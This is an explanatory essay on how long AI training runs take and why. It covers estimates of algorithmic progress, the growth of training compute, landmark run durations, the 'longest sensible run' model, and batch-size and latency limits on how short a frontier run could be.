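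The exponent of matrix multiplication likewise describes how the work grows for very large matrices. According to Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI claimed in November 2026 to have proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4 and to have formalised it in the proof checker Lean. None of the training records here depends on that result, and the exponent alone can't show whether a faster method would save time at the sizes used in training.

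In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the 22,000-fold gain in language models came about in the same way. They first removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from older networks to the transformer, cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining results from different papers this way can greatly overstate progress.

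Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017, at several sizes. For an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. For a harder target, it needed 29 times less. The loss of both networks fell as they used more compute, but the transformer's fell faster. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for the old network and C^−b for the new one, where C is compute, then:

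**compute saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)**

For example, if b were 40% larger than a, the saving would grow 2.5-fold each time the new network's compute rose tenfold.

For 2023, they took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the size of a run, based on the trend among notable models in general. The trend for the top models alone is steeper. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold since LSTMs:

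- 352-fold from the transformer,
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of text, known as Chinchilla scaling,
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

The annual rate of improvement therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers adopt the transformer once and then only build larger models. Their efficiency seems to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against the first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as the models get larger, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer remains twofold.

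It also undermines a common calculation. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain from better methods, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This estimate holds only if the 25-fold gain, which was measured on AlexNet's task, also applies to far larger runs.

The extrapolation is the weak point of the argument. The test networks had at most 29 million weights, and Ho wrote in his essay for Epoch AI that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The difference between a and b might not stay constant over that range. Ho quoted an estimate of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP from an earlier version of the paper. Part of the gap between that figure and 3,360 comes from revisions to the analysis.

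But Ho accepted that gains probably depend on scale and that most existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading. His main reservation was that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that improvement more easily.

### What counts as a better method

Byrnes (2026) builds on that result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts that the transformer made a huge difference, but thinks other improvements to the learning algorithm have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts the rest of what people call algorithmic progress in other categories, such as better data, longer inputs and programs that use the hardware better.

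Byrnes also thinks some estimates count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for one another, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But utilisation has only returned to its original level, and an outsider who assumed 60% utilisation when counting the extra chips has already included that gain.

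Byrnes roughly divided nanochat's 600-fold cost reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that makes better use of the chips and 8 for better data. The last three multiply to 100, close to the factor of 94 calculated above from times and peak speeds. Only the total has much support, because Byrnes chose the separate factors to show that his account was plausible.

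Several people who replied to Byrnes disagreed with him:

- One argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few of more than 40 innovations in recent models, and that Muon alone was worth about twofold. A co-author replied that the paper covered only the years up to early 2023.
- The same critic noted that reported utilisation in large runs had stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019, so software optimisation couldn't have contributed much. Byrnes reduced the role of optimisation in his second version.
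- Another reader doubted that the method of Ho and colleagues would mistake larger models for better algorithms. Their data include many transformers from different years, and if the later ones were no better at the same compute, the fit should find no progress. The reader conceded that compute and date rise together so closely that the data can't settle this well.
- A third thought that data and algorithms can't be separated, because developers now use algorithms to filter text and generate new examples.

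Beren Millidge had already discussed the role of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

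Multiplied together, the two gains would make a 44-fold saving. But going from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so the gains overlapped considerably. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from more varied text. They think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible at all.

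Gundlach instead attributed part of the saving since GPT-2 to using more text fewer times, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by making many passes through a small collection. He guessed that better text alone would give a two- to fourfold saving if the amount stayed the same.

The choice of score explains some of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and a better training collection helps only a little with that. Patel and Han used questions about knowledge and reasoning, for which educational text is much more useful. The size of the runs differed too:

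| Source | Fixed score | Training compute | Annual reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | up to 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.7× |
| Gundlach | text prediction, same data | about 10^18 FLOP | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | test questions | 10^19 FLOP | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | text prediction | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | text prediction | many sizes | about 3× |

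The controlled comparisons at small scale all give a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. The higher rates may still be right, but they come from statistics or extrapolation, because few people can afford to repeat a large run with old methods.

### What this means for letters

The 1989 digit run took 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the 10^16 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of perhaps 20-fold. If better methods save less on smaller jobs, they should have done little to shorten jobs as small as learning letters or digits.

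The digit records fit this. A plain network today needs two or three passes through MNIST to reach about 95% accuracy, or 6 × 10^10 to 9 × 10^10 FLOP. LeCun's team used about as much arithmetic for similar accuracy in 1989. The comparison is rough, because the images are different and a plain network isn't the most efficient choice. But Karpathy's modern methods also reduced errors and made training longer.

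Small tasks can benefit from better methods. People made training on CIFAR-10 at least 50 times more efficient in under seven years because they were competing to train the fastest. Few people have had a reason to do the same for digit recognition, where training already takes about a second.

Even a large gain from better methods would explain only part of the claimed fall in training time from a year to a second, which requires speed to double about 25 times. A 20-fold gain would account for 4.3 of those doublings, and a 44-fold gain for 5.5. Hardware and the way programs use it would have to account for the other 20 or so.

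This count can't include backpropagation, because no one has measured how much larger a 1960s perceptron would have needed to be to read handwriting as well as a network trained with backpropagation.

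## Why the largest training runs have not become shorter

The developers of the largest networks have used faster hardware and better methods to do bigger training runs instead of shorter ones. AlexNet trained for five and a half days in 2012. Grok 3, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, trained for about 90 days, according to a list of training runs from Epoch AI. Its chips together did arithmetic about 45 million times as fast as AlexNet's two GPUs, but the run contained about 740 million times as much arithmetic, so it took 16 times as long.

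Training runs of a fixed size have become much shorter. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about two weeks to train, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus, a computing site in Memphis, could repeat that run in under two hours. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, took 90 to 100 days. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has enough capacity for 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or one every 32 hours. Those runs would take place side by side, so the figure doesn't mean that a single run could finish in 32 hours.

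### The growth of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, about as fast as Moore's law. After that it doubled roughly every six months. From late 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, large companies also began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than others of the same date. The compute used for these larger models doubled about every ten months.

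The table's first three rows come from that paper and the others from later work by Epoch AI.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21 months | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022 | 72 systems of ordinary size | 6 months | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 10 months | 2.3× |
| 2010–May 2024 | the ten largest at each date | 5 months | 5.3× |
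| 2018–May 2024 | the ten largest at each date | 6 months | 4.2× |
| 2020–2026 | the five largest language models at each date | 5 months | 5× |

The early trend is uncertain because it depends on only 19 systems, and its doubling time is likely between 17 and 29 months. The separate trend for very large systems is even more doubtful, because Sevilla and colleagues first chose those systems by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical rule that selected the same ones.

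Their split helps explain why earlier estimates disagreed so widely. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, partly because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Both fitted one trend to a few systems of very different sizes. AlphaGo Zero is hard to fit into any such trend because it spent most of its compute playing simulated games to produce its own training data. Including it and its sister program AlphaGo Master lowered Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

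Epoch AI suggests, but isn't confident, that the slowdown around 2018 happened because laboratories had to start building large dedicated clusters. Early in the 2010s, experiments were small compared with the computers that researchers could already get, so a laboratory could grow its runs quickly by using more GPUs. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required these clusters, which take longer to set up.

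Epoch AI now estimates that the computing used for training has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year, and computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these two rates give roughly fivefold growth. The periods don't match exactly, but most of the growth evidently came from bigger budgets.

The very largest runs may have fallen behind this trend recently. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, xAI's model from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 3, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Developers publish less than they used to, so there may be larger runs that outsiders have not been able to estimate.

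### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute has grown mainly because runs use more chips, last longer and use chips with higher peak speeds, with chip speed contributing the least. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth rate to each of these factors, using 63 models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest when they came out.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of total growth |
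|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to growth of 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold measured directly, because the data behind each rate are missing for a different set of models. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

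With more and faster chips, a developer could do about 2.4 times as many operations per second each year. A run of fixed size would therefore have become 58% shorter every year, but the largest runs became 53% longer.

Training compute grew four- or fivefold a year, but according to Epoch AI the leading AI supercomputers grew only about 2.5-fold a year, so larger machines alone couldn't account for the increase. Developers also had to run the machines for longer, use them more efficiently or give a single run a larger share of them. In 2018, OpenAI had similarly attributed the growth of training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

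### How long landmark runs took

The next table gives training times for well-known models, almost all from Epoch AI's list. The average speed is the training compute divided by the training time, so delays during the run lower it.

| Year | Model | What it learned | Training compute in FLOP | Training time in days | Average speed in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | labelling photographs | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.5 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
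| 2014 | VGG16 | labelling photographs | 1.2 × 10^19 | 21 | 6.6 × 10^12 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | playing Go | 1.9 × 10^21 | 29 | 7.6 × 10^14 |
| 2017 | the first transformer | translation | 7.4 × 10^18 | 3.5 | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | filling gaps in text | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4 | 8.1 × 10^14 |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | playing the video game Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 296 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | continuing text | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
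| 2022 | PaLM | continuing text | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 4.5 × 10^17 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | text and images | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | text and images | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 5.8 × 10^18 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | continuing text | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| 2025 | Grok 3 | text and images | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| 2026 | xAI model with 10 trillion weights | not known | not known | about 60 | not known |

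Several of these numbers are estimates. The training time for GPT-4 comes from leaked data, according to which the run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Another list from Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, about 30% more than the figure in the table.

The evidence for the 2026 entry is the weakest. A personal blog, alby13 (2026), reports that Musk said in April that pre-training the 10-trillion-weight model takes about two months. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text.

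From AlexNet to Grok 3, training time rose by about 25% a year. Epoch AI found that training time for notable models of all sizes has risen by about 20% a year since 2010. It found a faster rise since 2020, of 40% a year (likely range 30% to 50%), for language models that were among the five largest when they came out.

Most of the increase in training time shown in the table happened between 2020 and 2023, when it rose from 15 days for GPT-3 to 95 for GPT-4. The next three landmark runs took between 89 and 100 days, even though Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4.

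Training runs of similar size can take very different amounts of time. Training Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and 3.8 × 10^24 operations. A run that ByteDance described in 2024 did slightly more operations in 21 days. A developer with few chips can still train a big model by waiting longer, so the length of a run is partly a choice. Forecasters have tried to work out how long a developer should be willing to wait.

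### The longest run worth doing

Chips and methods improve during a slow training run, so someone who starts later can buy better chips, use better methods and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *The longest training run* to calculate the longest run that makes sense.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish a model by a deadline T. The developer buys chips at time S, starts training at once and uses the same chips until the deadline. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at a steady exponential rate g, then:

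**total operations ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)**

The first factor is the length of the run, which shrinks as the developer waits. The second is the quality of the chips, which grows. To find the best starting time, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

**e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g**

Delaying the start of a training run by a day loses a day of training but makes each remaining day slightly more productive. If productivity grows at a rate of g per year, the delay is worthwhile only while more than 1/g years remain before the deadline. The best length for a run is therefore 1/g years, regardless of when the deadline falls.

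In 2022, computing per dollar on GPUs was growing at a continuous rate of g = 0.281 a year, which is 32% annual growth, or a doubling every 2.46 years. The best length for a training run was therefore 1/0.281, or about 3.55 years. A developer with a deadline five years away who started at once would get five years of computing on today's chips. Waiting about a year and a half for better chips would give the equivalent of 5.3 years on today's chips, and waiting four years would give only 3.1.

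Better methods make waiting more attractive. Sevilla and colleagues used the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year (a rate of 0.541). If the developer must keep the method chosen at the start, the rates add up to 0.822 and the best length for a training run falls to 1.22 years.

Growing budgets also shorten the best length for a run if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. Compute per run was doubling every 6.3 months at the time, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for 0.281 of that, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed the remaining 1.03 to rising investment. A developer that waits therefore gets both better chips and more money, so the best length is 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

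| What improves with time | Can the developer add new chips during the run? | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | no | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | no | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budget | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, methods and budget | yes | 10.2 months |

The 6.5 months in the fourth row was originally 2.52 months, because the first version of the article used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth of investment. The article was corrected in June 2023 after a reader noticed the error, but some of the error remains in the text. People who quote a limit of two or three months are probably repeating it.

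The last two rows assume the developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it on more chips. The developer then has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, because new money can buy chips during the run. Rising budgets therefore no longer shorten the limit, which returns to 3.6 years. But if the method is fixed at the start, a developer who starts later can still use a better one. Sevilla and colleagues added this case only in May 2026, and it gives a limit of 10.2 months at the 2022 growth rates.

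With more recent rates, the same calculation gives a shorter limit on the length of a run, about six months. This assumes that each year methods improve threefold, computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold and spending on training grows 3.5-fold.

### The forecast for 2027

In a 2025 update, Epoch AI returned to the case in which only chips and methods improve. It left out growing budgets because developers could probably add new chips during a run. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the natural logarithms of the two rates add up to 1.40 a year. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of that sum, 8.6 months, with a likely range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the largest runs kept lengthening by 40% a year, they would reach that limit in May 2027, with a likely range of August 2025 to September 2029.

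Most of the uncertainty about the limit comes from the rate at which methods improve. Controlled comparisons of small models found progress of around 1.6-fold a year, which would raise the limit to almost 16 months. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would lower it to less than five months. The rate at which chips improve matters much less. Even if computing per dollar grew only 6% a year, as it did for a while before mid-2024, threefold yearly progress in methods would keep the limit at around ten months.

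The rate of progress that matters for deciding whether to delay a run may also be lower than the total rate, because developers can adopt some improvements partway through training. Patel and Han attributed most of the recent gain they measured to better training text, which a developer can give to a half-trained model. Only improvements that a developer can't add mid-run, such as a new network design, are a reason to delay.

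Results also fall off gradually on either side of the best run length. Under the formula, a run half as long as the best one still delivers 82% of the best result, and a run twice as long delivers 74%. When the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run delivers about two-thirds of the best result, but the developer can start it more than five months later and use that time to test ideas before committing to them.

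If training times stop rising, training compute will probably grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. A developer that used all of the largest site for runs of constant length could therefore increase training compute only 3.3-fold a year, unless it also raised utilisation or spread a run across several sites.

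### What happened in 2026

The forecast implies that the largest runs should have taken about six months by April 2026 and should take 8.6 months a year later. Musk's figure of two months is a third of the six-month figure and shorter than the 90 days Grok 3 took.

This figure is second-hand, covers only pre-training, and is the only known duration for a 2026 frontier run, so it can't establish a trend. But the earlier landmark runs also lasted about three months, so training times may have stopped rising as early as 2023. If so, they stopped well before the forecast date and far below the expected limit.

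Chip shortages help explain why OpenAI didn't do a much longer or larger run in 2025. Epoch AI notes that each previous generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied roughly half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to answer users' requests and test new methods.

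OpenAI could in principle have used fewer chips for longer. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months for 10^27 FLOP, and 250,000 would need about four. Both runs would use the same number of chip-days, but the longer one would finish about six months later. According to Transformer, OpenAI was under strong pressure to release a better model by the summer, and extra training after pre-training was a cheaper way to get one. In You's forecast, no pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

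Large sites also let companies train several models at the same time. According to alby13, the 10-trillion-weight model was one of seven then being trained at Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that this site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so xAI could have put far more of that capacity into one run.

### Do developers plan this way?

Little evidence suggests that developers choose the length of a run by weighing it against future chips. In a 2023 test of the model against 95 recorded runs, the average run used a chip two and a half years old. Those developers got about half as much computing per dollar as they would have from the best available chips. If developers had been trading time against chip quality, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, but this pattern was absent in almost every year. Researchers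 who answered the testers' questions said that progress in chips and methods was too unpredictable to plan around.

Sevilla and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that the limit matters even if nobody does the calculation. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and in any quarter the model with the most compute will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. Laboratories that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind.

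That is a good argument for an upper limit, but it also implies that the leading runs should cluster around the best length. Since 2023 they have clustered at about three months, roughly a third of the 8.6-month limit. Three months would be the best length only if chips and methods together improved about 55-fold a year, faster than almost any published estimate. The absence of longer runs therefore only weakly supports the model, because anything else that kept runs short would also explain it.

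The assumption of smooth progress is also inaccurate, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips only every one or two years. A developer planning a three-month run often gains nothing by waiting three months, since the same chips are still on sale, but gains a lot by waiting if a new generation is about to arrive. Both versions of the forecast mention these jumps, and Epoch AI expects that including them wouldn't change its conclusions much. This is plausible for the 2025 version, in which methods contribute more than three-quarters of the total rate, but not for the 3.6-year limit, which depends entirely on chips.

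The model also treats the chips as an expense for a single run, although they remain useful afterwards. If the developer can use them for something else or rent chips by the hour, the best strategy is instead to wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on as many chips as possible. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their calculation doesn't cover a developer who rents a small part of a large cloud. In practice, the number of available chips and the difficulty of dividing one run among them limit how short the run can be.

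Other considerations they left out also favour shorter runs. Progress is unpredictable, so it is risky to tie up money in a long project. Equipment also fails. When Meta trained its language model OPT-175B, failures kept the team from running its 128 machines for more than a day or two without a break.

### Moving a half-trained model to new chips

A training run can move to newer chips partway through. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights in case a machine fails, and they can load that copy onto the new chips. If switching took no money or effort, the prospect of better hardware would be no reason to delay a run, because a run already under way could switch to it.

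Switching to a new generation of chips has drawbacks, however. They usually have more memory, different number formats and faster links between chips, which affects the best size and shape for a network. A model designed for the old chips may use the new ones poorly, and changing the number format can make training unstable. These drawbacks are small if the new chips are similar to the old ones, but large if they require a different kind of network.

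Epoch AI replied that hardware progress still matters even when developers can add chips during a run, because money spent on chips today can't buy better ones later. But this argument is about when to spend, so it applies less to a developer who already owns the chips and would otherwise leave them idle.

Better methods are harder to add to a run than better chips, as OpenAI Five shows. It trained for 296 days, which is the longest run in Epoch AI's list and exceeds the 8.6-month limit. OpenAI kept training the same system while changing the network and the training settings, and while the game itself changed. Afterwards, OpenAI trained a new system from scratch with the final design. The new system won 98% of its games against the original with only 20% as much training.

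The new system benefited from what OpenAI had learned during the first run, so OpenAI couldn't have started with the short one. But the comparison supports the model's basic idea that when methods improve quickly, much of a long run can be training that a later start would have made unnecessary.

### What counts as one run

Language models now go through more stages of training than they did when researchers began recording training times. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. They may also continue training an older model on new text instead of starting again. A training time that covers only pre-training leaves out this other training.

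The later stages of training used to be a small omission, but the publication Transformer reported in 2025 that their cost was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. The two trends in run length that begin before 2020 also exclude models that developers made by further training an existing one. Outside observers suspect that Grok 4, for example, began as the same pre-trained model as Grok 3, partly because xAI charged the same prices for both. If so, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute would include arithmetic that xAI had already done for Grok 3, and its training time could be either the time for the added stages or the total for both models.

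Building on an earlier model also weakens the case for a fixed limit on training time. A developer who stops every few months can change the training text, the tasks and the chips while keeping what the model has learned. Only the basic network design is hard to replace. The developer therefore has less reason to worry about starting too early, and could train the same weights for well over a year.

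Most of the computing behind a new model happens outside these stages. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that, before the final run, companies test ideas at different sizes, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. A final run of two or three months can therefore come at the end of a much longer project. Faster chips may shorten that project by letting researchers finish more experiments beforehand, even if the final run takes just as long.

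## Could a frontier run ever take a second?

The letter-recognition claim implies that training time halves every 2.4 years. Grok 3 took about 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, to train. About 23 halvings would reduce that to one second. If each halving takes 2.4 years, repeating the run would take one second around 2080.

A developer could try to reach a one-second run sooner by using more chips. To finish in a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 250 billion H100s at 40% utilisation, or the capacity of almost 170,000 sites like Colossus 2. In theory this wouldn't cost more, because the run takes the same 70 million chip-hours regardless of the number of chips.

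Nobody has 250 billion chips to rent out. But even if someone did, the run would take much longer than a second, because many of its calculations have to happen one after another.

### Karpathy's forecast for 2055

After repeating the 1989 digit run, Karpathy imagined how the networks of 2022 would look to someone in 2055 if the next 33 years went like the previous 33. He expected the networks of 2055 to work basically the same way but be about ten million times larger. A hobbyist could then train a leading 2022 model on a personal computer in about a minute.

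How ambitious this is depends on the model, which he didn't name. He estimated that large image networks need around 10^12 multiply-and-add pairs per image, so one training pass through a billion images would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Doing that in a minute requires 10^20 FLOP/s, about 45,000 times the peak of a B200. To reach that, chips would have to double in speed every two years until 2055, slightly faster than the doubling every 2.3 years that Epoch AI measured for 16-bit speed without matrix circuits.

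Google's language model PaLM, also from 2022, is a much harder case. It took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a one-minute run would need 19 million times the B200's peak speed. If chip speed kept doubling every 2.3 years, better methods would have to provide the remaining factor of about 1,700, an improvement of around 25% a year. That is slower than the progress researchers have measured in small language models, so the forecast is plausible as far as the amount of arithmetic goes.

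Karpathy also doubted that people would still train networks from scratch in 2055. He expected them to adapt a large existing network or just tell it in English what they wanted.

### Why adding chips stops helping

The simplest way to use more chips is to give each one a share of the batch. Each chip works out corrections for its own examples, the chips average their results, and they all make the same change to the weights. Twice as many chips can process a batch twice as large in the same time. The run finishes in half the time only if each step makes twice as much progress.

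With a small batch, the average correction is noisy. It points only roughly in the direction that would improve the network on all the data. A larger batch gives a more accurate direction, so the program can safely make a bigger change. Once the direction is nearly right, though, more examples hardly improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula:

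**(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1**

A run takes S steps to reach a given score and processes E examples on the way. S approaches its minimum, S_min, when batches are very large, and E approaches its minimum, E_min, when they are very small. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min. At that batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 100 million examples, so that the critical batch size is 10,000. If each chip handles 1,000 examples per step, the formula gives:

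| Chips | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,100 | 10.1 billion |

If every step takes the same time, going from one chip to 10 makes the run 5.5 times faster. Going from 10 to 100 makes it 1.8 times faster, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes it only 9% faster while using nine times as much arithmetic.

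McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 to more than 10 million. The smallest was for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, and the largest was for one that played the five-a-side version of Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because testing the full range was too expensive. They expected harder tasks to allow larger batches because the examples have less in common. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a run. As a network improves, the average correction shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so it takes more examples to find the right direction.

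### How many steps a large language model needs

A run of 10^26 FLOP with about 20 tokens per weight, the usual balance under Chinchilla scaling, would train 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. The number of steps depends on how many tokens one batch can usefully hold.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They used a stricter definition of the critical batch size, the point at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if larger batches worked perfectly. When they kept the amount of text fixed, a model ten times larger could use batches only about 20% larger. When the text grew along with the model, the batches could be three times larger. The useful batch size therefore depends mostly on the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches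 Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result in tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens:

**critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47**

For 18 trillion tokens, this comes to 39 million tokens per batch and, with the extra 20%, about 560,000 steps. In the 2018 formula, a run with 20% overhead takes six times the minimum number of steps, so even with batches of unlimited size, the model would need about 93,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, since the longest runs it is based on used only about 25 billion tokens.

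Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit more directly. They took copies of two OLMo language models from different points in training, trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. As training progressed, this size rose quickly from near zero and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models, although one had seven times as many weights as the other.

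This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, they needed 43% fewer steps and got a slightly lower loss. But if the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, a run with ten times as much text will need ten times as many steps.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gave batch size and steps separate terms in a formula for the loss:

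**loss = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ M^β + C ÷ K^γ**

N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The floor and the other letters are constants. Larger batches shrink the third term but not the last, so they can't fully make up for having too few steps.

Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 results from earlier training runs and found that the best batch size grows roughly as D^0.57. The number of steps therefore grows as D^0.43, so training on ten times as much text takes about 2.7 times as many steps. The best batch size here is the one that gives the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also distinguishes it from the critical batch size. Experiments with AdamW, the usual training method, contradict the 2018 formula's implication that the best batch is always a single example.

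### The shortest possible step

Each step also takes a minimum amount of time, because the calculation has to pass through the layers one at a time, first forwards and then back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out what this means for a whole run:

**shortest training time = 4 × L × t × (D ÷ b)**

L is the number of blocks in the network, and the 4 is there because each block requires two matrix multiplications in each direction. The shortest time for one multiplication is t, the batch size in tokens is b, and the number of steps is D ÷ b.

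On an A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubled this to allow for messages between chips, so t is 9 microseconds. At that value, a network with 100 blocks needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, however many chips it runs on. The table applies this to the 10^26-FLOP run.

| Source of the batch size | Tokens per batch | Steps | Shortest training time |
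|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, typical value | 4 million | 4.6 million | 4.6 hours |
| Merrill and colleagues, highest level reached | 17 million | 1.1 million | 65 minutes |
| Schaipp, best for the loss | 21 million | 850,000 | 51 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20% overhead | 39 million | 560,000 | 34 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, extrapolated | unlimited | 93,000 | 6 minutes |

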